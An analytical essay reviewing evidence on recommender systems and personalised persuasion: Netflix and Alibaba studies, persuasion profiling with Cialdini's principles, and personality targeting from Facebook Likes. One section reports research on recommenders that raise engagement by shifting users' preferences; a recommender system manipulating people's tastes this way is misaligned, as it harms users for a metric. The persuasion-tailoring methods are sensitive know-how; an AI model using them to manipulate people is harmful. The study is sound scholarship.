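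### What personalisation adds to viewing

Netflix subscribers pay a fixed fee, so the company's main concern is whether they find something to watch. Zielnicki and colleagues modelled the daily choices of about 2 million American subscribers among roughly 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In their model, the appeal of title j to viewer i on day t is

u_ijt = A_it · B_j + β_j + random variation

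A_it is the viewer's current profile and B_j is the title's list of numbers, as in matrix factorisation. β_j is a bonus that applies only if Netflix recommends the title that day, and its size depends on the title and the title's position on the page. The higher a title's appeal compared with everything else, including watching nothing, the more likely the viewer is to choose it.

Netflix normally recommends titles to people who already like similar ones, which makes it hard to separate the bonus from taste. But the company also adds some randomness to its recommendations so that it can learn from the results, and the researchers used this randomness to estimate the bonus. They could then simulate what people would watch under other recommender systems. They defined engagement as the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day.

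| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Basic matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

The comparison with popular titles comes closest to testing personalisation against a generic alternative. Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, would preserve two-thirds of the current system's advantage over recommending popular titles. Even random recommendations would reduce engagement by only 16%, although 80% of viewing hours come from recommendations. In the simulation, people could still search, and the "continue watching" row was unchanged.

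The model predicted viewing well in a separate experiment, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million people each. Its predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. However, the changes in that experiment were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests. Replacing every recommendation with a popular title is a much bigger change, so the 12% is an extrapolation. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, think the true losses would be larger because subscribers would trust the page less. But the most popular titles may not make the best generic list. If half of them are crime dramas, a list with something for every taste could do better.

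The model can also help to explain why a title does so well among the people to whom Netflix recommends it. Write T(1) and T(0) for their chances of watching it with and without the recommendation, and A(1) and A(0) for the same chances among average subscribers. The researchers split the gap between T(1) and A(0) as follows:

T(1) − A(0) = [T(0) − A(0)] + [A(1) − A(0)] + [(T(1) − T(0)) − (A(1) − A(0))]

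The gap has three parts, called selection, exposure and targeting. Selection accounts for 51.3% of the gap and reflects Netflix recommending titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Exposure, the effect of a recommendation on an average subscriber, accounts for 6.8%. Targeting accounts for the remaining 41.9% and measures how much more a recommendation affects the people Netflix chose than it affects everyone else.

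Suppose the gap for one title is 100 viewers per 10,000 people. A recommendation roughly triples an average subscriber's chance of watching, so the percentages imply numbers like these:

| | Viewers per 10,000 without the recommendation | With the recommendation | Added by the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subscribers | 3.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| People Netflix chose | 54.7 | 103.4 | 48.7 |

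Among the people Netflix chose to recommend a title to, more than half of those who watched it would have done so anyway. The recommendation added the other 48.7%, through exposure and targeting combined. Some of these added viewers would otherwise have watched a different title, so not all of their viewing was extra for Netflix.

The model gives a title in a particular position the same bonus for every viewer, so it doesn't allow for people who are easy to persuade. The bonus multiplies the odds of watching by a fixed factor, which has more effect on people who were already close to choosing the title. If it triples the odds, it adds about 2 viewers per 1,000 where 1 would have watched anyway, and about 38 where 20 would have. The model's assumptions therefore make the 41.9% a gain from matching, not from targeting people who are easy to persuade. If some subscribers follow recommendations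 whatever their tastes, the model would not detect it.

Aridor and colleagues provide experimental evidence on a narrower question, the effect of improving recommendations that are already personalised. In a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers from February to April 2025, Netflix kept one group on an old version of its recommender and gave the other every improvement it released. The improvements increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. The second figure is about a twentieth of the 4% that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to ten years of progress since matrix factorisation, which is a reasonable gain for two months of work.

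It is less clear whether people liked what they watched any better. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, but they also started more titles. As a share of titles started, both measures fell slightly, while the shares that reached 15 and 45 minutes did not change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people added a few titles they liked a little less than their usual choices. There could also be a similar pattern if the system had become better at getting people to press play but no better at finding things they enjoy. The researchers tried to correct for the additional titles but could not establish whether the recommendations matched people's tastes better or worse than before.

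### Whether recommendations change what people want

A recommendation can also make people want something they did not want before. Alibaba's experiment provides some evidence of this. Without personal data, the software recommended furniture and groceries on the home page more than four times as often, because these categories, which on Alibaba include pillows, tableware and bin bags, appeal to almost everyone. Customers then viewed 26% more of these products in search. Even people whose main interest had been something else viewed more of them, and their search terms became more general, as if they were only starting to consider what to buy.

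Yuan and colleagues interpret this as people forming new demand, though some people may just have been reminded of things they needed, such as bin bags they had run out of. Either way, the home page led people to look for things they would not otherwise have looked for that day. But Alibaba had already stopped using their personal data, so the effect came from showing the products more often rather than from tailoring.

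Laboratory experiments can separate influence from matching by changing the recommendation while keeping the item the same. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt and colleagues showed people ratings that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, but raised some and lowered others. After people watched a television programme or read a joke, their own ratings shifted towards the ones they had seen. Yuan and colleagues describe the displayed rating as an anchor for a preference the person is still forming.

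In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same team also found that people were willing to pay more for songs with higher predicted ratings, even when the researchers had assigned the ratings at random. The effect remained when people had to listen to a sample of the song before naming a price.

A random rating can't improve the match between a song and a listener, so its effect is persuasion. Showing someone a predicted rating amounts to telling her she will like the item, which is in effect an argument for it. But the experiments don't show that tailoring makes the argument stronger, because the random ratings contained no information about the person. People may have trusted the ratings because they believed they were personal, or any number might have had the same effect, including an average rating from other customers.

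Anchoring also distorts the ratings that the system learns from. If an inflated prediction leads Ana to give a film 4 stars instead of 3, the system will use the 4 as evidence of her taste and recommend more films like that one. Its predictions will look more accurate than they are, because people's ratings have moved towards them.

A shift in ratings may not last. If recommendations have lastingly changed people's tastes, the change should still appear after the recommendations stop. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray that tested this. When a shopping assistant included a particular product feature in its recommendations, people gave that feature more weight in their choices, and they continued to do so when they later chose without the assistant.

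If tastes can change in this way, a system that aims to maximise viewing over a long period could gain by changing them. For a viewer with the numbers (1, 1), the best match among the three films from the earlier example is the spy thriller, which scores 3, while the war film scores 2.5. If watching the war film changed her numbers to (2, 0.5), the next war film would score 4.25. Two evenings of thrillers would give a total of 6, and two evenings of war films 6.75. A system that maximises each evening's score separately would start with the thriller, but one that maximises the total would start with the war film.

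Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated people whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Systems that optimised for long-term engagement could increase it by shifting these preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. This shows the incentive can exist, but the size of any shift depends on how the researchers programmed the simulated people, so the study is not evidence that Netflix or Alibaba changes its customers' tastes in this way.

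Carroll and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to penalise the system for moving people's preferences away from those the researchers considered safe, such as the preferences people would have developed without its influence. The penalised system avoided manipulating people and still produced engagement. To use this method, a company would have to estimate how its customers' tastes would have developed without recommendations, which is difficult on a service where most viewing starts from a recommendation.

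## Choosing the argument for each person

If software has learned that Ana prefers action films and Ben prefers romances, it can show them different films. It could also learn which reasons each of them responds to, and use different reasons to sell them both the same film. Researchers have built such systems and tested them in email reminders, diet advice and online shops. The systems sometimes did better than one message repeated to everybody, but there is much less evidence that learning about each person caused the improvement.

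### Cialdini's six principles

Most of these systems choose among some or all of Cialdini's six persuasion principles. A shop could use any of the six to sell the same running shoe.

| Principle | The tendency it relies on | How a shop might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People return favours | Send a free pair of socks before advertising the shoe |
| Commitment | People act in line with what they have said or done | Remind a customer that she has signed up for a race |
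| Consensus, or social proof | People do what others do | Call the shoe this month's best seller |
| Authority | People defer to experts | Quote a physiotherapist |
| Scarcity | People value what is hard to get | Mention that only three pairs are left |
| Liking | People say yes to those they like | Show that a friend bought the shoe |

The principles can work as mental shortcuts. If a shoe has almost sold out, many runners have probably decided that it was worth the money, so a customer can treat its scarcity as a sign of quality without comparing it with other shoes. Psychologists call this the peripheral route to persuasion, as opposed to the central route, in which people weigh the merits of an argument. The shortcut is often reasonable, but it fails if the shoe is scarce only because the shop stocked very few pairs.

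Kaptein and van Halteren note that other researchers have counted 40, 64 or more than 100 ways to persuade people. A short list suits software that learns from individuals, because each extra principle means fewer responses per principle from each person. Kaptein and van Halteren also cite evidence that combining principles does not necessarily make people more likely to comply, so a shop may gain nothing by using every principle in the same advert.

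### When a principle backfires

Choosing between principles is only worthwhile if people respond to them differently. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, tested this with 179 students, who rated science-fiction novels of similar price and popularity. A line above each book gave a supposed reason for its selection. These lines appealed to consensus (such as "Over a million copies sold!"), authority or scarcity, except for two control messages that used no principle.

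On average, authority and consensus raised the ratings, while scarcity had no clear effect. But the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41.3% of the students, and significantly below zero for 12.8%. If the estimates follow a bell curve with 41.3% of them below zero, their standard deviation is about four and a half times the average effect. The small average benefit would then be the net result of large gains among some people and large losses among others.

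The 41.3% probably overstates how many people the principle puts off. Each student saw only two books with each principle, so a bad mood or a dislike of those two books could look like a dislike of popular things. In a second experiment, 70 students used a mock online bookshop in three sessions about a week apart. Some consistently responded better to experts and others to popularity, so passing moods can't explain most of the variation. But this experiment had no control messages, so it can't show whether either principle did worse than no persuasion at all.

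Age, gender and personality scores explained only part of the differences between students. Two people with similar personalities may still react differently to the same principle, which is the main argument for building a persuasion profile from a person's own responses.

It is less clear how far such a profile would carry over to other purchases. McFarland writes in *Selling in the digital age* that a customer who is receptive to social proof will probably be receptive to it in all kinds of sales settings. Kaptein and Eckles found stable differences over three weeks, but only in how people rated books. Someone who follows the crowd when choosing a novel might prefer an expert's advice when choosing a mortgage.

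### How a persuasion profile learns

Kaptein and van Halteren built a profiling system for a commercial exercise service. Customers carried a small activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer before the service could give them feedback. If they had not connected it for three days, the service emailed them a reminder, and another after six days.

The system has to recognise the same customer each time but doesn't need her name, so the exercise service identified each customer by a scrambled code. The system also needs several versions of the same request. The exercise service could send the plain reminder or add a paragraph based on authority, consensus or scarcity. For example, customers might read that experienced coaches recommended frequent uploads (authority), or that thousands of people connected their monitors at least once a week (consensus).

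Finally, the system has to measure whether the request worked. It recorded a success if the customer connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening the email. This measure is imperfect because some customers would have connected the monitor that day anyway.

The simplest profile would record how often each principle had worked on a customer. After one email, however, the success rate can only be 0% or 100%. The system therefore combines the customer's record with a starting estimate. Write μ for the starting estimate of the chance of success, and M for the weight it receives, expressed as a number of emails. After k successes in n emails, the new estimate is

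(k + Mμ) / (n + M)

The weight depends on how uncertain the starting estimate is. If its variance is V, then

M = μ(1 − μ)/V − 1

This is called a Beta-Binomial model. A beta distribution describes the uncertainty about the chance of success, and a binomial distribution describes how many successes to expect for any given chance.

Kaptein and van Halteren used starting estimates of 0.52 for authority, 0.50 for consensus, 0.47 for scarcity and 0.39 for the plain email. This order matched a pretest in which 80 people rated how motivating the messages were. Each estimate had a variance of 0.1, which gave it about as much weight as 1.5 emails, so a customer's own responses soon counted for more.

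Suppose that authority has worked on a customer once in four emails, and consensus twice in three.

| | Authority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate (μ) | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Weight (M) | 1.496 | 1.5 |
| Successes | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Calculation | (1 + 0.778) / 5.496 | (2 + 0.75) / 4.5 |
| New estimate | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The customer's actual success rates are 0.25 and 0.67, and the starting estimates pull both towards the middle.

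Seven emails are very little evidence. If authority messages had done worse only by chance, a system that then sent consensus messages every time would never collect the data to show it. Kaptein and van Halteren used randomised probability matching, also known as Thompson sampling, to balance using existing results against gathering new ones. The software draws a random number from the beta distribution for each version and sends the version with the highest draw.

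With only these two principles to choose from, consensus would win about 84% of the draws and authority about 16%. As the record grows, each distribution narrows and the weaker principle wins less often. A version the customer has never received has a very wide distribution, so its draws are often close to 0 or 1, and a high draw soon gets it tried.

But most companies don't contact one person often enough to learn much. Customers in this trial received about nine reminders each, little more than two for each of the three principles and the plain email. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need to send someone more than 300 emails of each kind to distinguish reliably between a principle that works on her 25% of the time and one that works 35% of the time. The software can improve its choices without that much certainty, but nine emails provide little data.

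The starting estimates were also about twice the actual success rates. When an authority email failed, the estimate for authority fell from 0.52 to 0.31, well below the starting estimates for consensus and scarcity. Since roughly three in four reminders failed, the system would often have switched to a different principle after each attempt. For many customers, its early choices would have looked much like a rotation of the available messages.

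### The trial with 1,129 customers

Kaptein and van Halteren tested the system on 1,129 new customers in the first half of 2011. They randomly assigned each customer to receive the plain email, an authority email, a randomly chosen version or the version chosen by the adaptive system. They included the authority group because people in the pretest had rated that principle highest.

The table's first two columns of figures are the raw results. Dropouts are customers who did not connect the monitor in the last 30 days of the trial. The last column is calculated for a customer who starts with a 30% chance of responding, using the rates of decline that Kaptein and van Halteren estimated.

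| Version received | Success rate | Dropouts | Chance of success after ten more reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.5% | 25.1% | 20% |
| Authority | 24.2% | 26.0% | 19% |
| Random | 25.6% | 20.8% | 23% |
| Adaptive | 26.3% | 18.9% | 27% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate and the adaptive system came second. Differences this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.50), so they aren't evidence that any one approach was better overall.

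Kaptein and van Halteren nevertheless report a benefit because the adaptive messages lost their effect more slowly. With each further reminder, the odds of success fell by about 1.5% in the adaptive group, compared with 5% for the plain email and 6% for authority. Both differences were statistically significant. This result is compatible with the raw figures, because a message that works well at first can decline quickly and still have the highest average.

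The estimated decline depends on the statistical model's questionable assumption that all four groups started at the same point and differed only in how fast they declined. If the plain email really did work better at first, forcing its line through that shared point could have distorted its estimated slope.

A slower decline would be valuable to a service that sends reminders for months, but personalisation may not have caused it. Customers in the adaptive group received varied messages, while the plain group received the same email every time and the authority group received only two versions. The random group also received varied messages, but these were not chosen using a profile. By the estimates in the table, random variety would account for about two-fifths of the adaptive system's advantage over the plain email. The remaining difference, between the adaptive and random groups, was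 not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

The dropout figures also suggest that variety mattered. About 20% of customers in the two groups with varied messages dropped out, compared with about 26% in the other two. The adaptive and random groups differed by only two percentage points. However, the differences in dropout across the four groups were not statistically significant either.

The trial also shows why it is hard to choose the best generic message in advance. People in the pretest rated the authority message the most motivating, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, and the plain email the least, at 3.46. In the trial, the order was reversed. Chance could explain the reversal, but the authority message was probably not a strong generic alternative to the adaptive system. On the raw figures, the plain email was the stronger alternative, and the adaptive system did not beat it.

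There was still some evidence that customers differed in which principles worked on them, because the statistical model fit the data better when it allowed for such differences (p = 0.006). Customers can therefore differ in ways that personalisation could use, even when a company can't learn enough about each of them to do so.

### Fitted messages against a random mixture

A company can avoid some of this slow learning by asking people about themselves first. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes explicit profiles, based on questionnaires, from implicit profiles, based on behaviour. A questionnaire can guide even the first message, but it depends on people accurately reporting what influences them.

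One trial used a questionnaire to select text messages that encouraged people to eat fewer unhealthy snacks. The messages used authority, commitment, consensus and scarcity. The experts who wrote them left out reciprocity and liking because it is hard to do someone a favour or create a friendship by text message.

People kept a food diary for two weeks and received one message a day in the second week. One group received messages based on the principle that suited them best according to the questionnaire, another received messages based on the principle that suited them worst, and a third received randomly selected messages. An early analysis by a team that included Kaptein found that the best-suited messages worked better than random ones. In *Persuasive Messages*, Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014) reanalysed the data and found no such advantage.

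| Messages | People | Snacks per day, first week | Snacks per day, second week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-fitting | 16 | 1.21 | 1.27 | +0.06 |
| Best-fitting | 21 | 1.10 | 0.65 | −0.44 |
| Random | 18 | 1.14 | 0.47 | −0.67 |

Best-fitting messages worked significantly better than worst-fitting ones, but so did random messages, much as generic messages did in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment.

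Mayer and colleagues conclude that fitted and random messages were equally effective, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an advantage of 0.2 snacks a day for the fitted messages to a disadvantage of almost 0.7. The researchers also excluded about half of the 112 people who started the diary, because they made too few entries. People who keep a diary conscientiously may respond to advice differently from those who give up.

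Mayer and colleagues suggest that people get bored with even the best argument if they hear it every day. This would also help explain the pattern in the reminder trial. The reminder system's formula gives every past email the same weight. A better system might record when a person last saw each principle and wait a while before using it again.

### Tests in online shops

An online shop can learn from many more people than an exercise service. Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, tested a profiling system in a shop and reported higher revenue than with a non-adaptive version. *Dynamically Adapting Sales Influence Tactics in E-Commerce* reports a later field experiment, which also showed that adapting the persuasion principle to individual customers could increase revenue. How much of either gain can be attributed to personalisation depends on whether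 the adaptive version was compared with the best generic message.

Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen (2018), in *Automated adaptive selling*, tested the method in three more shops. One sold bath products, one sold lingerie and one sold goods in flash sales. In the first two, the software could place one of three labels above a product: "our choice" (authority), "best seller" (consensus) or "limited availability" (scarcity). One group of customers saw labels chosen by the adaptive system, another saw random labels and a third saw none.

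McFarland reports that adaptive labels attracted more clicks than random labels, which attracted more than no labels. This result is more favourable to the adaptive system than the reminder trial was, because the adaptive system did better than random variety. But no group saw the best single label throughout, so the advantage may have had nothing to do with differences between customers.

Suppose that "best seller" gets 6 clicks per 100 views from every kind of customer, "our choice" gets 4 and "limited availability" gets 2. Choosing labels at random would average 4 clicks. Software that learned from earlier customers would show "best seller" more and more often, and its average would approach 6. It would beat random choice by up to 50% even though every kind of customer responded in the same way. The system in these shops used previous customers' responses to make its initial estimates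 for each new one, so at least part of its advantage could have come from finding the label that worked best overall.

The shops also counted clicks, which included putting a product in the basket, rather than purchases, so the effect on sales is unknown.

Labels such as "best seller" and "limited availability" are also factual claims about a product. If software chooses labels by what works on each customer, the shop has to make sure it chooses only from those that are true of the product. Otherwise the shop would be deceiving each customer with the false label most likely to persuade them.

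Some of the people who developed or promoted persuasion profiling had a commercial interest in it. Cardinal Path's marketing blog post *Persuasion Profiling* introduces Kaptein as a co-founder of Science Rockstars and PersuasionAPI. Kaptein nevertheless published the unflattering success rates from the reminder trial. Zoovu, which sells digital sales assistants, promotes profiling with the claim that "How You Sell Matters More Than What You Sell". The label and reminder experiments can't support that claim, because they didn't compare the effect of a better argument with that of a better product.

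### Explanations beside recommended items

Recommender systems often explain why they suggested an item, and a company can use the explanation to argue for that item. Gkika and Lekakos (2014), in *The persuasive role of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested whether explanations based on Cialdini's principles made people more willing to watch a film. First, 148 people rated 20 films, giving their intention to watch any they had not seen. The system then recommended each person a film they had shown little interest in and asked them to rate it again with each of six explanations.

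Participants' intention to watch the film increased on average. The most effective explanations were that the film had won three Oscars, an appeal to authority, and that 87% of users had given it four or five stars, an appeal to social proof.

Some of the increase would probably have occurred without any explanation. People rate the same film differently at different times, and Gkika and Lekakos selected films with low first ratings. Some of those ratings would have been lower than the person would usually give that film, so a second rating would tend to be higher. The researchers could not measure this effect because they had no group that rated the films again without an explanation.

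The comparison between explanations is more reliable because all six followed the same first rating. However, everyone saw all six, so the comparison doesn't support personalisation. It suggests that authority and social proof would make good generic explanations. Both also contain relevant information, since a film that has won Oscars or pleased most viewers is more likely to be good. People may have changed their minds because of that information more than because of a general tendency to defer to experts or follow a crowd.

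*Users' Responsiveness to Persuasive Techniques in Recommender Systems* (Alslaity and Tran, 2021) reports a survey that asked 279 people how much explanations based on various persuasion principles would influence them, without using a real recommender system. The average score for every principle was positive, from 2.12 for scarcity to 3.03 for social proof. But the scale ran from −1 to 5, with one negative answer, one neutral and five positive. Someone who picked answers at random would average 2, so the positive scores are weak evidence that the explanations would work.

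Differences between the principles are more informative, but they are hard to turn into profiles. Men gave authority higher scores than women did, while there were no significant differences between age groups. Scores for three principles also differed between films and shopping, most of all for commitment, so a profile built in one setting may be unreliable in another. But the wording also changed. The commitment message for films mentioned the kind people enjoy watching, while the one for shopping mentioned the kind of items they usually buy. People may have reacted to the difference between enjoyment and habit.

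A recommender system can also choose which argument to show each person. In the project that Burtell and Woodside cited, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues predicted which persuasive strategies would suit an office worker from the responses of similar people, much as Netflix recommends films. This could reduce how much a company has to learn about each person. For example, if people who respond to expert advice also tend to respond to personal targets, someone's response to one strategy helps predict their response to the other.

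Newcomers with no recorded responses are still a problem for this method. Sánchez-Corcuera, Casado-Mansilla and colleagues (2020), in *Persuasion-based recommender system ensambling matrix factorisation and active learning models*, added active learning, in which software selects the questions whose answers will most improve its predictions. They compared the recommender with and without active learning. This can show which version is better, but not whether tailored advice saves more energy than good advice given to everyone.

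Streaming services can also personalise the picture that advertises a film. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (2017) describes a system that might advertise *Good Will Hunting* by showing the film's couple to someone who watches many romances and the comedian Robin Williams to someone who watches comedies. Like the reminder system, it learns from people's responses while continuing to try alternatives. Netflix tested it against software that learned which single picture worked best for everyone, and its engineers reported that the personalised pictures did better.

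That test used the strong generic comparison that the labels experiment lacked. But unlike a "best seller" label, the pictures show viewers something about the film. A romance fan who sees the couple learns that the film contains a love story, which may be a good reason for her to watch it. The same picture could also mislead her if the love story is a small part of the film.

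## Fitting the message to a person's traits

Software that learns from a customer's responses has no data on her when she first arrives. A company can make a better first guess if it already knows something about her character or outlook. To advertise the same hotel, a travel firm might show an outgoing customer a picture of the crowded pool bar and a shy one a picture of a quiet balcony. Marketers call this psychological targeting, and they often infer the traits from what people do online. Messages that fit a person's traits usually persuade better than messages that clash with them. Matched messages have a smaller advantage over one good message for everybody, and in some experiments that advantage almost disappears.

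### Why a match might persuade

In the 1950s, psychologists began to argue that people's attitudes serve a purpose. One driver may like her car because it never breaks down, while her brother likes his because the neighbours admire it. An advert about reliability addresses her reason but would do little to persuade him. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) uses the term motivational matching for fitting messages to differences in people's goals, needs or values.

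Much health advice is tailored to correct a person's beliefs or comment on her habits, on the assumption that everybody wants to be healthy. For example, a leaflet might tell someone who doubts the value of sunscreen how much it lowers her risk of cancer. With motivational matching, the leaflet would focus on wrinkles instead if she cared more about those.

Psychologists have suggested several reasons why matching a message to people's traits might make it more persuasive. A message about something people care about seems relevant, so they are more likely to read and think about it. It may also be easier to process because it uses ideas they already have, and people tend to trust what they find easy to understand. Finally, it can fit how they see themselves, so that agreeing with it feels in character.

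Matching a message to a person's traits does not guarantee that it will persuade them. If the match makes them pay closer attention, they are more likely to notice a weak argument. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also cite research in which a matched message made distressing medical information more distressing, and so increased resistance to it.

The evidence on relevance is fairly consistent. *How effective is tailored print communication?*, an early review of health materials, found that people read and remembered tailored leaflets better than similar untailored ones and thought them more relevant or credible. In six of eight comparisons, the tailored version also changed behaviour more. But a tailored leaflet can contain more useful information as well as fit the reader better. For example, it can include what a smoker's own habit costs her each year, which a general leaflet can't.

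### Inferring traits from Likes

Psychologists often describe personality using five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They normally measure these with a questionnaire, which few customers would fill in for an advertiser. Facebook Likes, the pages and topics that people publicly say they like, offered a way to estimate the traits without a questionnaire.

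Researchers start with volunteers who complete the questionnaire and share their Likes. Software then works out how people who like a particular page differ in personality from people who don't. In its simplest form, the prediction for someone new is a sum:

predicted extraversion = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here, *a* is a starting score, *x₁* is 1 if the person likes the first page and 0 if not, and *b₁* is the number of points this Like adds or subtracts. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who liked Lady Gaga were likely to be extraverts and those who liked the science-fiction series *Battlestar Galactica* were likely to be introverts. If the starting score is 50, liking Lady Gaga adds 3 points and liking *Battlestar Galactica* subtracts 4, someone who likes both would score 49.

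With only 10 Likes, such software judged people's traits more accurately than their co-workers did, and with 70 it did better than their close friends. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites 300 Likes as the number needed to do better than a husband or wife. It also links personality to the text people choose to read online, so a company might be able to profile someone who never Likes anything.

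A prediction can be more accurate than a co-worker's and still be inaccurate, since co-workers may be poor judges. Advertisers may also have far fewer than 70 Likes to work with. Suppose half of a site's users are extraverts, half like a certain page, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. Then 65% of the people who like the page are extraverts. If an advertiser sends all of them a message written for extraverts, 35% of the recipients won't be extraverts.

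### What the meta-analyses found

Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues combined 702 experiments on motivational matching, with 206,482 participants. The average effect of a matched message was r = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). If half of all the people in a study did what the message asked, an effect of this size would mean that about 60% of the matched group and 40% of the comparison group did so.

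That is much larger than the r = 0.074 that *Does tailoring matter?* found for printed health materials. Part of the difference may come from matching to motives instead of beliefs and habits, but the two meta-analyses also cover different outcomes and people. The health figure is for behaviour, while the larger one also includes attitudes and intentions. Nearly two-thirds of the 702 experiments used students. Among patients and people at risk of an illness, the effect of motivational matching also fell below 0.10.

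The result also depended on what the comparison group received.

| Message the comparison group received | Average advantage of the matched message (r) |
|---|---|
| One that conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 |
| A mismatch of unclear type | 0.28 |
| One unrelated to the person's motives | 0.19 |
| A generic message | 0.17 |
| A mixture of appeals to different motives | 0.17 |
| A weaker match | 0.16 |

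For a company that already has a generic campaign, the relevant figure is 0.17, which is still a substantial effect, equivalent to about 58% against 42% in the example above. However, researchers in these studies had not usually tested dozens of generic messages to find the best, as a large advertiser might, so the advantage over the best one could be smaller. The rows also come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

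The effect also varied with how researchers learned about people's motives. It averaged 0.17 when they measured the motives directly and 0.14 when they inferred them, for instance by assuming that Americans have individualistic values, though this difference was not statistically significant. The effect was largest, at 0.22, in experiments that created the motive, such as by getting people to think about a certain goal just before they read the message. An advertiser who relies on Likes is inferring traits, so the overall average of 0.20 probably overstates the effect she can expect.

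Individual results varied widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about half of all matching effects are 0.20 or larger, but around one in ten is −0.20 or lower, meaning the matched message does clearly worse. Matching worked better for consumer products than for health, and better in the short term than later.

Experiments that find no effect are harder to publish, which could have inflated the average. The researchers found little sign of this when they compared journal articles with unpublished dissertations. But many results testing whether two kinds of people preferred different messages barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance. This pattern can appear when researchers try several analyses and report only the one that gives a significant result.

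*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) reviews a wider range of research and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Across meta-analyses of many ways of varying a message, the average effects had a median of r = 0.10. Effects were not larger when researchers specified the conditions in which a design choice should work, such as a certain kind of audience or topic. The median was 0.07 with one such condition and 0.06 with two. Motivational matching may be an exception, though its results vary so much that an advertiser can't assume her campaign will succeed.

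### Gains from matching and losses from mismatching

The table above suggests that part of the apparent benefit of matching comes from the harm done by messages that conflict with people's motives. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues separated the benefit from the harm in their 2025 experiments by adding a neutral message.

The first experiment measured only the harm. In it, 689 American adults rated six reasons for volunteering, such as helping their careers or acting on their values. They then read a favourable description of a volunteer post at a recycling centre that also mentioned some drawbacks. For most participants, the drawbacks threatened one of the six reasons. Someone who volunteers to learn, for instance, might read that the supervisor could give inaccurate information about the work. A neutral version mentioned only general drawbacks.

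People viewed the post less favourably the more the message conflicted with what they wanted from volunteering. Their attitudes averaged 5.52 on a seven-point scale after the neutral version, 4.67 when the drawback threatened a reason for volunteering that mattered less to them, and 4.23 when it threatened one that mattered more.

In the second experiment, 1,101 Americans each saw one of three adverts for an invented charity that worked to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal advert emphasised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative one emphasised neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral one emphasised meetings with community leaders. People across the political spectrum liked the neutral advert about equally.

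Compared with the neutral advert, the liberal one improved a moderate liberal's attitude to the charity by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, and the conservative one worsened it by an estimated 1.05. The matched adverts did significantly better than the neutral one only among people with strong political views.

The researchers' estimates can also show what a campaign would have gained from tailoring. The participants were spread evenly across the political spectrum. If everyone left of centre had received the liberal advert and everyone right of centre the conservative one, attitudes would have been about 0.04 standard deviations lower on average than if everyone had received the neutral advert. Sending the political adverts only to people near the two ends of the scale would have raised the average by about 0.06 standard deviations. If the study had not included the neutral advert,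 the same data would have looked like strong evidence for tailoring.

These experiments were designed to provoke conflict, and the adverts described the charity's goals in openly political terms. A picture of a quiet balcony is unlikely to offend an extravert in the same way. Mismatching should therefore do less harm in most commercial advertising, but this also means that matching has less harm to prevent.

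### The Facebook experiments

The best-known test of psychological targeting took place on Facebook. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues, describes three field experiments with adverts that reached more than 3.5 million people. Adverts matched to people's extraversion or openness led to up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

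One experiment used adverts for a British online beauty shop. Matz and Kosinski say they chose the ten Likes associated with the highest extraversion scores and the ten associated with the lowest. They then targeted people who had these Likes with five adverts written for extraverts and five written for introverts. According to Cambridge Judge Business School (2017), liking "Socialising" was one sign of extraversion, and liking the science-fiction series *Stargate* was one sign of introversion. The method therefore used very little information about each person.

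The news report *One Facebook ‘like’ is all it takes to target adverts, academics find* says the campaign reached more than 3 million women aged 18 to 40, of whom more than 10,000 clicked on an advert, and led to 390 purchases. Matched adverts produced 54% more sales than mismatched ones. If equal numbers of women saw each kind, that would be about 236 purchases from matched adverts and 154 from mismatched ones, or roughly 16 and 10 for every 100,000 women. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large, but the gap amounts to about one extra purchase for every 18,000 women who saw a matched advert.

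Because the 54% compares matched adverts with mismatched ones, it doesn't show how much a shop would gain over its best generic advert.

In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection that Facebook had influenced who saw each advert. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as women who like a certain page, but the platform's software decides which members of that audience see the advert. It makes this selection separately for each advert, favouring people who are likely to respond. The women who saw the extravert advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the introvert advert, even if both groups came from the same audience.

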